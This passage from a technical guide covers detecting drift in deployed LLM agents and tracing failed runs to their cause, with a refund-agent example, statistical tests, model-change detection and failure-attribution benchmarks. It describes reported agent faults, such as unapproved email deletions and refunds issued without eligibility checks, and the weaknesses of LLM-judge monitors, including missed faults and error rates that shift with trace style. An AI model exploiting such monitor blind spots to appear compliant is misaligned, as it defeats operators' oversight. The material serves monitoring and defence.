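Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group, then combines the group averages by weight. Rath calculates it in windows of 50 interactions and uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. He counts a workflow as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

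Several of the measures would be useful on their own, but the combined index can hide a serious problem. If staff had to correct every decision an agent made, the human intervention measure could fall from 1 to 0, but the index would fall only to 0.93 if the other 11 measures stayed at 1. A quarter of the index's weight is for coordination between agents, which doesn't apply to an agent that works alone.

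Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows, supposedly covering 3 to 18 months of use. The simulation modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate of drift in such a simulation depends on its assumptions, so it can't show how quickly real agents drift. The paper's limitations section confusingly refers to data from financial services and "observation windows" of 18 months, as though Rath had followed real systems.

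The headline figures have other problems. The median of 73 interactions before drift began is based on a threshold of 0.85, although drift is defined using 0.75. A quarter of drifting cases supposedly began by interaction 52, but a 50-interaction window ending there would still include 18 of the 20 baseline interactions.

The 42% is a relative fall. The success rate was 87.3% in workflows with an index above 0.85 and 50.6% in those with an index below 0.70, a difference of about 37 percentage points. The index already includes errors and human intervention, so workflows with low scores would be expected to perform worse. Rath's claim that three remedies together reduce drift by 81.5% is also based on simulation. An operator could borrow some of the measures, but none of these figures is a sound basis for deciding how often to restart an agent.

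### Remedies tested on real models

Experiments directly support restating a rule after each summary. When Chen put the rule back after compaction, which added about 47 tokens, violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The effect was weaker in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, where restating the rule once reduced the share of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30% to 13%. This may be because a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, the summary changed Yue's request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

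The harness can restate only the rules it has stored. *RECAP* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the original task prompt through every compaction, but rules the user adds later can still be lost. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any rules into a separate list, which the harness added to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. When agents had to choose between two actions, only one of which followed the rule, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

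The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a refund policy that arrives as a tool result. The shop could put the policy in the system prompt instead, if its harness preserves the prompt during compaction. It could also check the 30-day limit in ordinary code, which would work regardless of what the summary left out.

Storing information outside the context helps if the agent can find what it needs. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable benchmark scores partly to work files that the agents could reread after compaction. But saving the entire conversation to a file did not improve on ordinary summaries, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark from 0.38 to about 0.24. A short file with the goal, the rules and the remaining steps might work better than a complete record, but that test did not include one.

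A fresh context removes the earlier behaviour that an agent might imitate. In Menon and colleagues' tests, newer models kept to their goal under pressure when they started from scratch, but many did not when they continued GPT-4o-mini's history. The comparison is imperfect because the models that continued this history also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. An operator who starts a new agent partway through a task should therefore give it the goal and the current records, and explicitly tell it to correct earlier mistakes. Salle and colleagues suggest that future work compare compaction with splitting a task among several agents, each with a fresh context.

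To check whether stored memories are causing drift, the shop can run the same requests several times with the agent's March memory, several times with its June memory and several times with no memory, changing nothing else. If the agent grants invalid claims only with the June memory, staff can review the notes added since March, remove the suspect ones and repeat the test.

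## How to detect drift in a running system

An operator detects drift by comparing an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline. For the refund agent, the shop could proceed like this:

1. Record a baseline while the agent is working well.
2. Run the same set of test tasks every night.
3. Watch live traffic for changes in what the agent does and how often staff correct it.
4. Compare each new model, prompt or harness version with the current one before releasing it to all customers.
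5. Decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version.

In 2025, 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers. These teams relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different customers different versions and compare the results. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated a deployed agent, 74% had people check its output, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also had people review some cases.

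### The baseline and the test tasks

The baseline should include several runs of each test task, a sample of traces from live requests, and the configuration that produced them. Staff should check some of the decisions in the baseline. If the agent was already counting the 30-day refund period from the order date when the baseline was recorded in March, comparing later runs with it will never reveal the mistake. The nightly tests should use the same harness and route to the model as customers' requests, but with a simulated refund tool.

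The operator then needs to know how much the agent's results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model that should show no difference beyond chance. The shop could compare odd and even nights in March. If those differ by two percentage points, a two-point fall in June is little evidence of drift. When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed.

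One overall score can hide drift. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, so it would not have shown up in an average over all the questions. If a shop's refund agent becomes more lenient, it will approve more valid claims but also more invalid ones, so its average score may not change. The shop should track valid claims, invalid claims and cases that should go to staff separately.

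Whether a test detects drift can also depend on the agent's settings. After Kaplan trained a reasoning model on data that was up to three-quarters harmful, its answers looked normal with reasoning switched on but had clearly shifted with reasoning switched off. An operator should therefore retest an agent before reducing its reasoning to save money. Kaplan created this drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a provider's update causes drift like this.

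### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What it can reveal in the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success on test tasks | More wrong decisions on known cases | Requests unlike the test tasks |
| Tool-call frequencies | Fewer refunds or more handoffs to staff | Wrong refunds and wrong refusals that cancel out |
| Length of the action sequence | Skipped policy checks or repeated lookups | A wrong amount in an otherwise normal run |
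| Cost per run | Longer reasoning, retries and loops | Errors that cost no more than correct decisions |
| Corrections by staff | Decisions that reviewers reject | Errors that busy or trusting reviewers accept |
| Customer complaints | Wrongly refused refunds | Refunds that customers should not have received |
| LLM-judge scores | Errors visible in the trace | Errors the judge can't see or overlooks |

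Tool frequencies, sequence length and cost are useful because they can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Yagubyan proposes similarity in tool order as a measure of this kind, since agents with a more stable order were more often correct. That finding comes from comparing different models and tasks at one time, so it does not establish that a change in one agent's tool order predicts a fall in its success rate.

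To compare tool frequencies, the shop can use Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose that these were the shares of all tool calls:

| Tool | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 40% | 40% |
| Fetch policy | 30% | 20% |
| Issue refund | 20% | 15% |
| Hand case to staff | 10% | 25% |

The divergence is 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. To interpret it, the shop needs to know how much divergence chance alone would produce, which it can estimate with a permutation test. It pools the runs from both months, shuffles them into two random groups, calculates the divergence between the groups, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.034 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The shop should shuffle whole runs rather than individual calls, because the calls within a run depend on each other.

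With enough traces, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the shop should also decide how large a difference must be to matter. A large difference isn't necessarily bad, since more handoffs to staff could be the right response to harder claims.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the agent decided 90% of requests correctly in March, and the shop wants to be able to detect a fall to 87%. A test of two proportions needs about this many runs on each side:

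n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. The result is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 independent runs in March and another 1,770 in June. If staff check 50 decisions a day, the second sample takes five weeks.

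Large drops in accuracy take far fewer runs to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with an illustrative example, not based on data, of a company whose agent falls from 93% to 71% accuracy in two days without setting off an alert. By the same formula, 44 runs on each side would be enough to detect that drop.

The shop can reduce the number by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. They call the share of such tasks the flip rate. If nothing has really changed, the variance of the difference in success rates is the flip rate divided by the number of tasks, so the number of tasks needed is roughly (z₁ + z₂)² × flip rate / (p₁ − p₂)². For the same three-point fall:

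| Flip rate | Tasks needed, each run once per version |
|---|---|
| 20.4% (the two results on a task are unrelated) | 1,780 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 5% | 440 |

Pairing helps most when the agent is consistent. An inconsistent agent flips on many tasks even if nothing has changed.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, which cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. But they designed the test for technical changes such as compressing a model. A new prompt or tool could break a task the agent has always handled correctly, so the shop should keep those tasks for comparing harness versions.

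Repeated runs can't replace different tasks in a comparison either. Suppose the shop runs each of 20 tasks 90 times with both the old and new versions. The old version always succeeds on 18 tasks and the new one on 17, and both always fail the rest, so success falls from 90% to 85%. Treating the 1,800 runs per version as independent gives this fall a standard error of 1.1 points, so it looks certain. But only one task in 20 got worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of customers' requests affected runs from 0.1% to 25%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates standard errors that account for repeated runs of the same task.

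### Slow changes and repeated checks

If the shop checks 20 metrics every day at the 5% level, it will get an average of one false alarm a day (20 × 0.05) even if nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, 64% of days will have at least one false alarm, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, so that each metric has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The shop would then get a false alarm about every 20 days. But at this stricter level, detecting the fall from 90% to 87% takes about 3,370 runs on each side instead of 1,770. It may be better to let only two or three metrics set off an alarm and use the others to investigate it.

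Repeatedly checking one comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst compares two identical versions every day as data accumulate and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false alarm within 20 days is about 25%. Some newer tests allow continuous checking. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes one that places imaginary bets that new data will differ from the baseline. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%.

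For slow changes, a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would each look harmless. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the method dates from 1954 and comes from quality control. After each day i, the operator calculates:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − K)

Here xᵢ is the day's value, μ is the normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when S reaches a set threshold.

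Suppose staff check 100 random decisions a day and normally find 10 errors. The shop wants to detect a rise to 13, so it sets K to half the difference, 1.5, and the threshold to 15. If the first three days have 12, 9 and 15 errors, S is 0.5, then 0, then 3.5. While the agent is working normally, S keeps falling back towards zero. Once errors average 13 a day, S rises by about 1.5 a day and reaches the threshold in about ten days. A rule that triggers an alarm only when a single day has 20 or more errors would take a month on average to detect the rise. Either rule would give less than one false alarm a year.

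The chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the normal number of errors is really 11.5, the chart will give a false alarm about every five weeks. A baseline of 500 decisions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a mistake of that size is quite likely. Thresholds also transfer poorly between models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

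The same method can work within a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to an agent's successive steps, because when drift is slow, each step can look normal compared with the one before.

### Testing whether the model has changed

An operator can also test the model directly, without tasks or correct answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to a model at two different times, or to two providers of the same model, and test whether the outputs come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two outputs as the share of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the samples. If outputs from the same period match at 30% of positions and outputs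 from different periods match at 20%, the statistic is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A permutation test then estimates the probability of a value at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.

With 25 prompts and about ten samples of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 commercial services running Llama models, at less than $1 each. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

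Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model a single letter and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the one token the model picks. On a benchmark of small changes to models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The providers they asked did not reply or would not give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they tested on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them.

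*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its output alone. The method searches for short prompts that leave two possible next tokens almost equally likely, so that repeated requests at temperature zero return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can make it return only one of them. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts three times each, and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The provider had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a completely different one.

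These tests are sensitive enough to react to changes that don't affect refund decisions, but they can miss faults that affect few requests. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a shop sending 15 test requests a day would have had an 11% chance of encountering it on any given day. The tests also can't detect a change in the shop's harness or data. A change in their results is best treated as a reason to run the shop's own test tasks straight away.

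### LLM judges as monitors

An LLM judge can grade every live trace, but its accuracy depends on what it sees and what the operator asks it to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one deliberate fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply matched the correct version. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible.

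A 14-billion-parameter judge model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 runs with deliberate faults, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. It was much worse at checking the reply, missing 41 of 50 invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. It also flagged only 6 of 13 faulty runs by a real agent, so the results on deliberate faults may overstate how well it detects real ones.

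False alarms matter because most live runs are correct. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily decisions were faulty, the judge that saw only the reply would flag about 31 of the faulty decisions and 314 correct ones.

A judge can also record a problem without anyone finding out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automated check that decided whether a conversation passed had flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for them, so the judge scored 113 as "brand voice", and the automated check did not use any of the judge's scores. The researchers generated the conversations to be difficult,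 so the judge might miss fewer problems in ordinary traffic.

Other studies report much better agreement with people. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges with written notes on what each task required had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. Two raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an LLM judge and a rule-based check of whether the tool results supported an answer agreed on 77.6% of traces, but the kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers and so would often agree by chance.

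A judge may also get the average right and individual cases wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the judge and human raters each passed 29 of 245 attempts by computer-using agents to recover from an error, but only 22 attempts passed both, so the human raters failed about a quarter of the attempts the judge passed.

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the average. Zhang and colleagues use this formula:

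true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that it does not flag. If the judge flags 6% of decisions, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected estimate of the error rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 3.9%. The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rate of zero from an insensitive judge gives no useful estimate of the true rate.

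The judge's biases cancel only in part when they are the same before and after a change, though Kaplan argues that they cancel out and so matter less for detecting drift. With the error rates above, a rise in wrong decisions from 10% to 13% appears as a rise from 10.7% to 13.0%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 3,070 runs on each side of the change instead of 1,770.

The biases may also change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so an operator can't assume that the rates will be the same for a different agent. If a new version of the refund agent writes longer traces, the judge might miss more errors, and the agent would appear to have improved. The shop should therefore have people check a random sample of decisions from each version.

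The judge can also drift. Mohammadi ran the same judge on the same traces in August and October 2026, using a newer version of the program that runs the model in October. The share of runs flagged for one type of fault fell by 54 percentage points. To detect this kind of drift, the shop can keep a fixed set of traces that people have graded and run the judge on them regularly. To compare June with March, it should run the current judge on the traces from both months.

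### Late answers, changing traffic and old test tasks

Teams discover some errors only after weeks and never discover others. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that learned about its insurance agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. A shop would hear from some of the customers it wrongly refused a refund, but rarely from those it refunded by mistake.

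Regular checks of random decisions are the best substitute. Suppose the judge flags 60 of a day's 1,000 decisions, and staff review all 60 and find 30 errors. They also review 47 of the other 940, chosen at random, and find two errors. Each of those 47 represents 20 decisions, so the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 errors, compared with 30 if staff had reviewed only the flagged decisions. One day's estimate is very rough, because two errors out of 47 are compatible with anything from 5 to 137 errors among the 940. The shop would need to combine several weeks of reviews.

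The agent's success rate can also fall because customers' requests have changed. Suppose the agent decides 95% of simple claims and 70% of disputed ones correctly. In March, 20% of claims are disputed and its overall success rate is 90%. In June, 32% are disputed and the rate is 87%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. The shop should compare each kind of claim separately, or recalculate June's overall rate using March's mix of claims. If the success rate on the nightly tests hasn't changed, that also points to a change in requests.

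Another response to changing traffic is to update the baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes fixed limits, based on an initial period, from adaptive limits, based on a recent window. Adaptive limits suit a system that changes naturally, but they can miss slow drift because they move with it. If success falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, it drops from 90% to 81% in three months. The average of the previous 30 days is never more than about 1.6 points higher than the current rate, so no single comparison looks alarming. The shop could use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and keep the March baseline to detect slow ones.

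The test tasks also need updating. If the shop shortens its refund period to 14 days, some of the stored answers become wrong, and the set won't cover new products or new kinds of dispute. Developers who keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes may also raise its test score without helping customers. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with a small set of questions and answers and kept adding cases from real use after experts had reviewed them. Keeping the old tasks that are still valid when adding new ones lets the shop compare results over time.

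### Staged release and rollback

The shop can test a new version in stages, first running it alongside the old version on the test tasks, then on copies of live requests with a simulated refund tool. If the results are good, it gives the new version to a random 5% of customers, and later to everyone. During the 5% stage, both versions handle the same traffic on the same days, so a change in customers' requests can't explain a difference between them. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised "soak periods" of limited use before wider release for any change that might make the agent less capable.

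A small first stage limits the damage from a faulty version, but only large faults show up quickly. If the new version handled 50 of 1,000 daily requests and staff checked all the decisions, a fall in success from 90% to 70% would show up within about a day, but a fall to 87% would take three weeks. If each version handled half the requests, the smaller fall would show up in less than four days, but a faulty version would affect ten times as many customers each day.

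The shop should write its rollback rules before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. They might be:

- Stop the agent immediately if it refunds more than the purchase price or discloses another customer's data.
- Return to the old version if its success rate is significantly higher in the planned comparison, or if the CUSUM chart sets off an alarm.
- Extend the trial if the result is unclear, and release the new version only once the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than three points.

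The last rule keeps the shop from treating a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is wrong, because a trial with few requests will often show no significant difference between a good version and a bad one.

A rollback also requires a working older version. The shop can restore its own prompt or harness, but it can't undo a change on the provider's servers or bring back a retired model. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent. If no older version is available, the shop can require staff approval for refunds and refusals until the problem is fixed.

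Returning to the old version doesn't correct decisions the faulty version already made. The shop should keep the faulty version's traces so it can find the cause and identify customers whose requests it needs to review again.

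## How to find the step that caused a failure

Once an operator knows that a run has failed, the next task is to find out where it went wrong. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent refunded a kettle delivered 41 days ago, although the policy allows only 30 days. The trace has four rounds:

1. The agent looked up the order and learned that the kettle cost $40 and arrived 41 days ago.
2. It fetched the policy. The search returned two paragraphs, the current 30-day rule and a 60-day rule from a Christmas offer that had expired.
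3. It issued a refund of $40.
4. It told the customer that the money was on its way.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. For example, an agent might make a wrong payment in round 3 because of a mistake in round 2.

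The operator can test a suspected cause by restoring the agent to its state just before the refund, changing one thing it had read, and checking whether it still issues the refund. This is possible only if the trace contains enough information to rebuild that state.

### What a trace needs to contain

| Record | What it can settle in the kettle case |
|---|---|
| The exact context sent to the model in each round | Whether both policy paragraphs reached the model |
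| Model snapshot, harness version and settings | Whether a replay uses the same agent |
| Tool definitions, and the arguments, result, status and time of each call | Whether the order lookup really returned 41 days |
| Retrieved documents and their versions | Where the 60-day rule came from |
| Stored memory at the start of the run | Whether an old note encouraged the refund |
| The model's raw output, and any retries or fallbacks | Whether the model requested the refund or the harness misread its output |

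Hydari and Iqbal also recommend controlling the version of the code that parses the model's output, the validation rules and the timing.

The step that caused a failure is harder to find when the log keeps only what the agent produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs with complete traces. Most of the runs came from teams of agents, in which one agent plans the work and others browse the web or handle files. With the complete trace, a language model identified the responsible agent in 66% of failures and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those rates fell to 54% and 17%.

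Even a detailed trace can omit basic information. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated traces, includes an example that identifies the model only by an alias, claude-3-7-sonnet-latest, and has an empty field for its settings. The paper names the snapshot, but someone with only the trace would have to guess which version ran.

### Standard formats and private data

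OpenTelemetry is an open framework for recording traces, metrics and logs in a form that tools from different vendors can read. OpenInference adds conventions for AI applications, including fields for model calls, retrieved documents and tool use. A trace in these formats is made up of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. Deshpande and colleagues used OpenInference for their traces.

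A trace in a standard format may not contain the cause of a failure. Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench* with 216 faulty runs of a simulated workflow that had to update one record, such as an order. They inserted a reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. Everything after that worked properly, so the workflow updated the wrong record and only a final check revealed the mistake. Five models then tried to find the step where the wrong reference entered.

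With full traces, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step that caused the failure in 97% of faulty runs, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, found it in 34%. Zhu and Pu then hid all inputs, outputs and tool data. The models still detected most of the failures, but none found the right step in more than 0.5% of them. The results were just as poor when the models saw only the fields that map directly onto generic OpenTelemetry fields. There, the models blamed the update to the wrong record in 99% of their answers, but that update was only the symptom.

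OpenTelemetry traces may still be able to hold the necessary evidence. Zhu and Pu used the same narrow set of fields for both standards and left out the content of the agent's decisions, which the traces in TRAIL include. Operators should check what content their tracing software stores, because a dashboard can detect every failure without providing any evidence of which step caused it.

Complete traces conflict with privacy. The kettle run's context contains the customer's name, address and everything the customer wrote. But the most useful information in Zhu and Pu's tests was the content of the faulty decision, the reference data behind it and the component that made it. None of this has to identify a customer, so the shop could replace names, addresses and card numbers with consistent placeholders and keep the dates, amounts and policy text. Zhu and Pu removed whole groups of fields,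 so their study doesn't show how well placeholders would work.

Placeholders also change what the model reads, so a replay that uses them is not exact. The shop learns of some errors weeks later, so keeping originals only for runs already known to have failed would miss some it needs. The shop could instead encrypt all the originals, let only people investigating a failure open them, and delete them when customers can no longer dispute the decision, if the law allows it to keep them that long.

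### Replaying the refund

The operator can investigate the kettle refund in four steps.

1. Find the first abnormal action. One way is to align the failed trace with traces of successful runs, as Gupta and colleagues did to find where pairs of runs diverged. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. In their documentation assistant, 90% of the runs that found the right page went on searching afterwards. In the kettle run, the two lookups are normal, the policy result in round 2 is suspicious, and the refund in round 3 is the first action that breaks the rules.

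2. Rebuild the context just before that action, using the recorded tool results, and let the model choose its next action again in a dry run, so that no money moves.

3. Repeat this 20 times without changing anything. The same context can lead to different actions because of sampling and server arithmetic, so one replay proves little. Suppose the model issues the refund in 6 of the 20 replays, and refuses or hands the case to staff in the other 14.

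4. Change one element and repeat. The operator deletes the expired 60-day paragraph and runs 20 more replays. None issues the refund.

It is best to alternate the changed and unchanged replays so that a temporary fault on the provider's servers can't affect only one group. Each replay needs a single model call, so 40 of them cost little. Running each replay to the end would also show the final outcome, but would require simulated tools.

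### What 6 in 20 against 0 in 20 establishes

If the expired paragraph made no difference and six of the 40 replays were going to go wrong anyway, the chance that all six would fall in the unchanged group is C(20, 6) / C(40, 6) = 38,760 / 3,838,380, or about 1%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction gives 2%. This result, from Fisher's exact test, is good evidence that the paragraph made a wrong refund more likely at this step. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 8 to 52 percentage points.

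The paragraph created a risk of the refund but did not guarantee it, since the model made an acceptable choice in 14 replays that included the paragraph. This customer's run was one of the bad ones by chance.

The result also doesn't show that deleting the paragraph solves the problem. After zero errors in 20 replays, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true rates were 30% with the paragraph and 14% without it, nearly half of the wrong refunds at this step would have happened anyway.

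Deleting the paragraph that contains the 60-day rule also shortens the context. To check whether the change in length affected the error rate, the operator can restore that paragraph and delete an unrelated one of similar length. If the rule matters and not the length, the error rate should stay near 30%.

The evidence is weaker if the operator tried many changes and this was the one that worked. With ten changes, the corrected threshold is 0.5%, and a result of 2% doesn't meet it. A fresh set of replays would show whether the promising change really works. Smaller effects need more replays. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 15% takes about 120 replays with the change and 120 without it, by the formula for comparing two success rates.

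These replays cover only one customer's request. The shop can search its stored traces to see how often the expired paragraph reached the model in other cases. It also has to find out why the search returned that paragraph. If nobody removed the Christmas offer from the policy index, that is the fault to fix, and changing the model's instructions would not correct it.

### Classifying failures

A taxonomy of failures helps an operator see which kinds occur most often. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has 14 failure modes in three categories. The modes include disobeying the task specification, losing the conversation history, repeating steps and ignoring another agent's input. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), though the sample was small. MAST classifies failures but doesn't identify the step that caused them, so it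 has no accuracy figure for finding steps.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that belong to different owners and keep private records can fail in other ways, such as when one agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

TRAIL's taxonomy suits the shop's single agent better. It covers errors of reasoning, errors of planning and coordination, and system faults such as rate limits or missing passwords. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the 841 errors in its 148 traces. The categories can overlap. For example, the kettle refund could count as poor retrieval, because the search returned an expired rule, or as a failure to follow instructions, because the current rule was there too.

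### Asking a model to find the step

Replaying every step of a long run would take a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether a language model can read a trace and identify the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting only the later steps to fit, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

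Three experts labelled the failures, which took them 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the logs, either whole or one step at a time. With the whole log, it identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. In the systems that an algorithm had assembled, where runs had at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step about 13% of the time when given the whole log, while random guessing would have found it 19% of the time.

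The models were more useful for finding which agent caused the most failures overall. In the dataset's one hand-built system, a team of five agents, every method identified that agent correctly. An operator could therefore use attribution to decide which part of a system to examine first, without relying on the result for any single run.

TRAIL requires a model to find and classify every error in a trace, including errors that did not cause a failure. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in research tasks and 5% in programming tasks. Some traces were too long for the models to read.

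| Benchmark | Data | Best result at publication | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failures | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% | Unsure about 15–30% of labels |
| TRAIL | 148 traces, 841 errors | Location and type together 11% | Reviewers changed about 5% of spans |
| TraceElephant | 220 failures | Agent 66.7%, step 33.3% | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 for agents, 0.64 for steps |

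The agreement figures aren't directly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa, but the 5% for TRAIL is the number of changes reviewers made to existing labels, as a share of all spans. Checking existing labels tends to produce fewer disagreements than labelling from scratch. Only 29% of spans contained an error, so the number of changes was nearly a fifth of the number of spans with errors.

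### Results in 2026

Newer models are much better at finding the step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55% step accuracy and 71% agent accuracy on the algorithm-assembled part of Who&When, using Claude Opus 5, which was not given the correct answers to the tasks. The previous best step accuracy was 52%.

Most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. Under the same conditions, the simple step-by-step method found the step that caused the failure in 15% of cases with GPT-4o and 42% with Claude Opus 5, and the new method added another 13 points. On the longer runs of the hand-built system in Who&When, the new method found the step in 29% of cases, compared with 26% for the simple method. Judging by the percentages, there were 58 failures, so the difference is two cases.

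An approximate answer is often good enough to start an investigation. *DeFA* (2026) reports that in tests, the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When failures and came within three steps in about 60%. Many of these runs have no more than ten steps, so coming within three narrows the search less than it would in a longer run.

Attribution scores are higher on artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its creators made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run, and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know what caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution "nearly saturated" on the collection's single-agent runs.

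But inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the labels. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. The five models that Zhu and Pu tested found up to 97% of inserted faults, but only 10% to 24% of the decisive steps in natural failures from TraceElephant. Zhu and Pu shortened each recorded request to 3,000 characters for that test, which probably removed some of the evidence.

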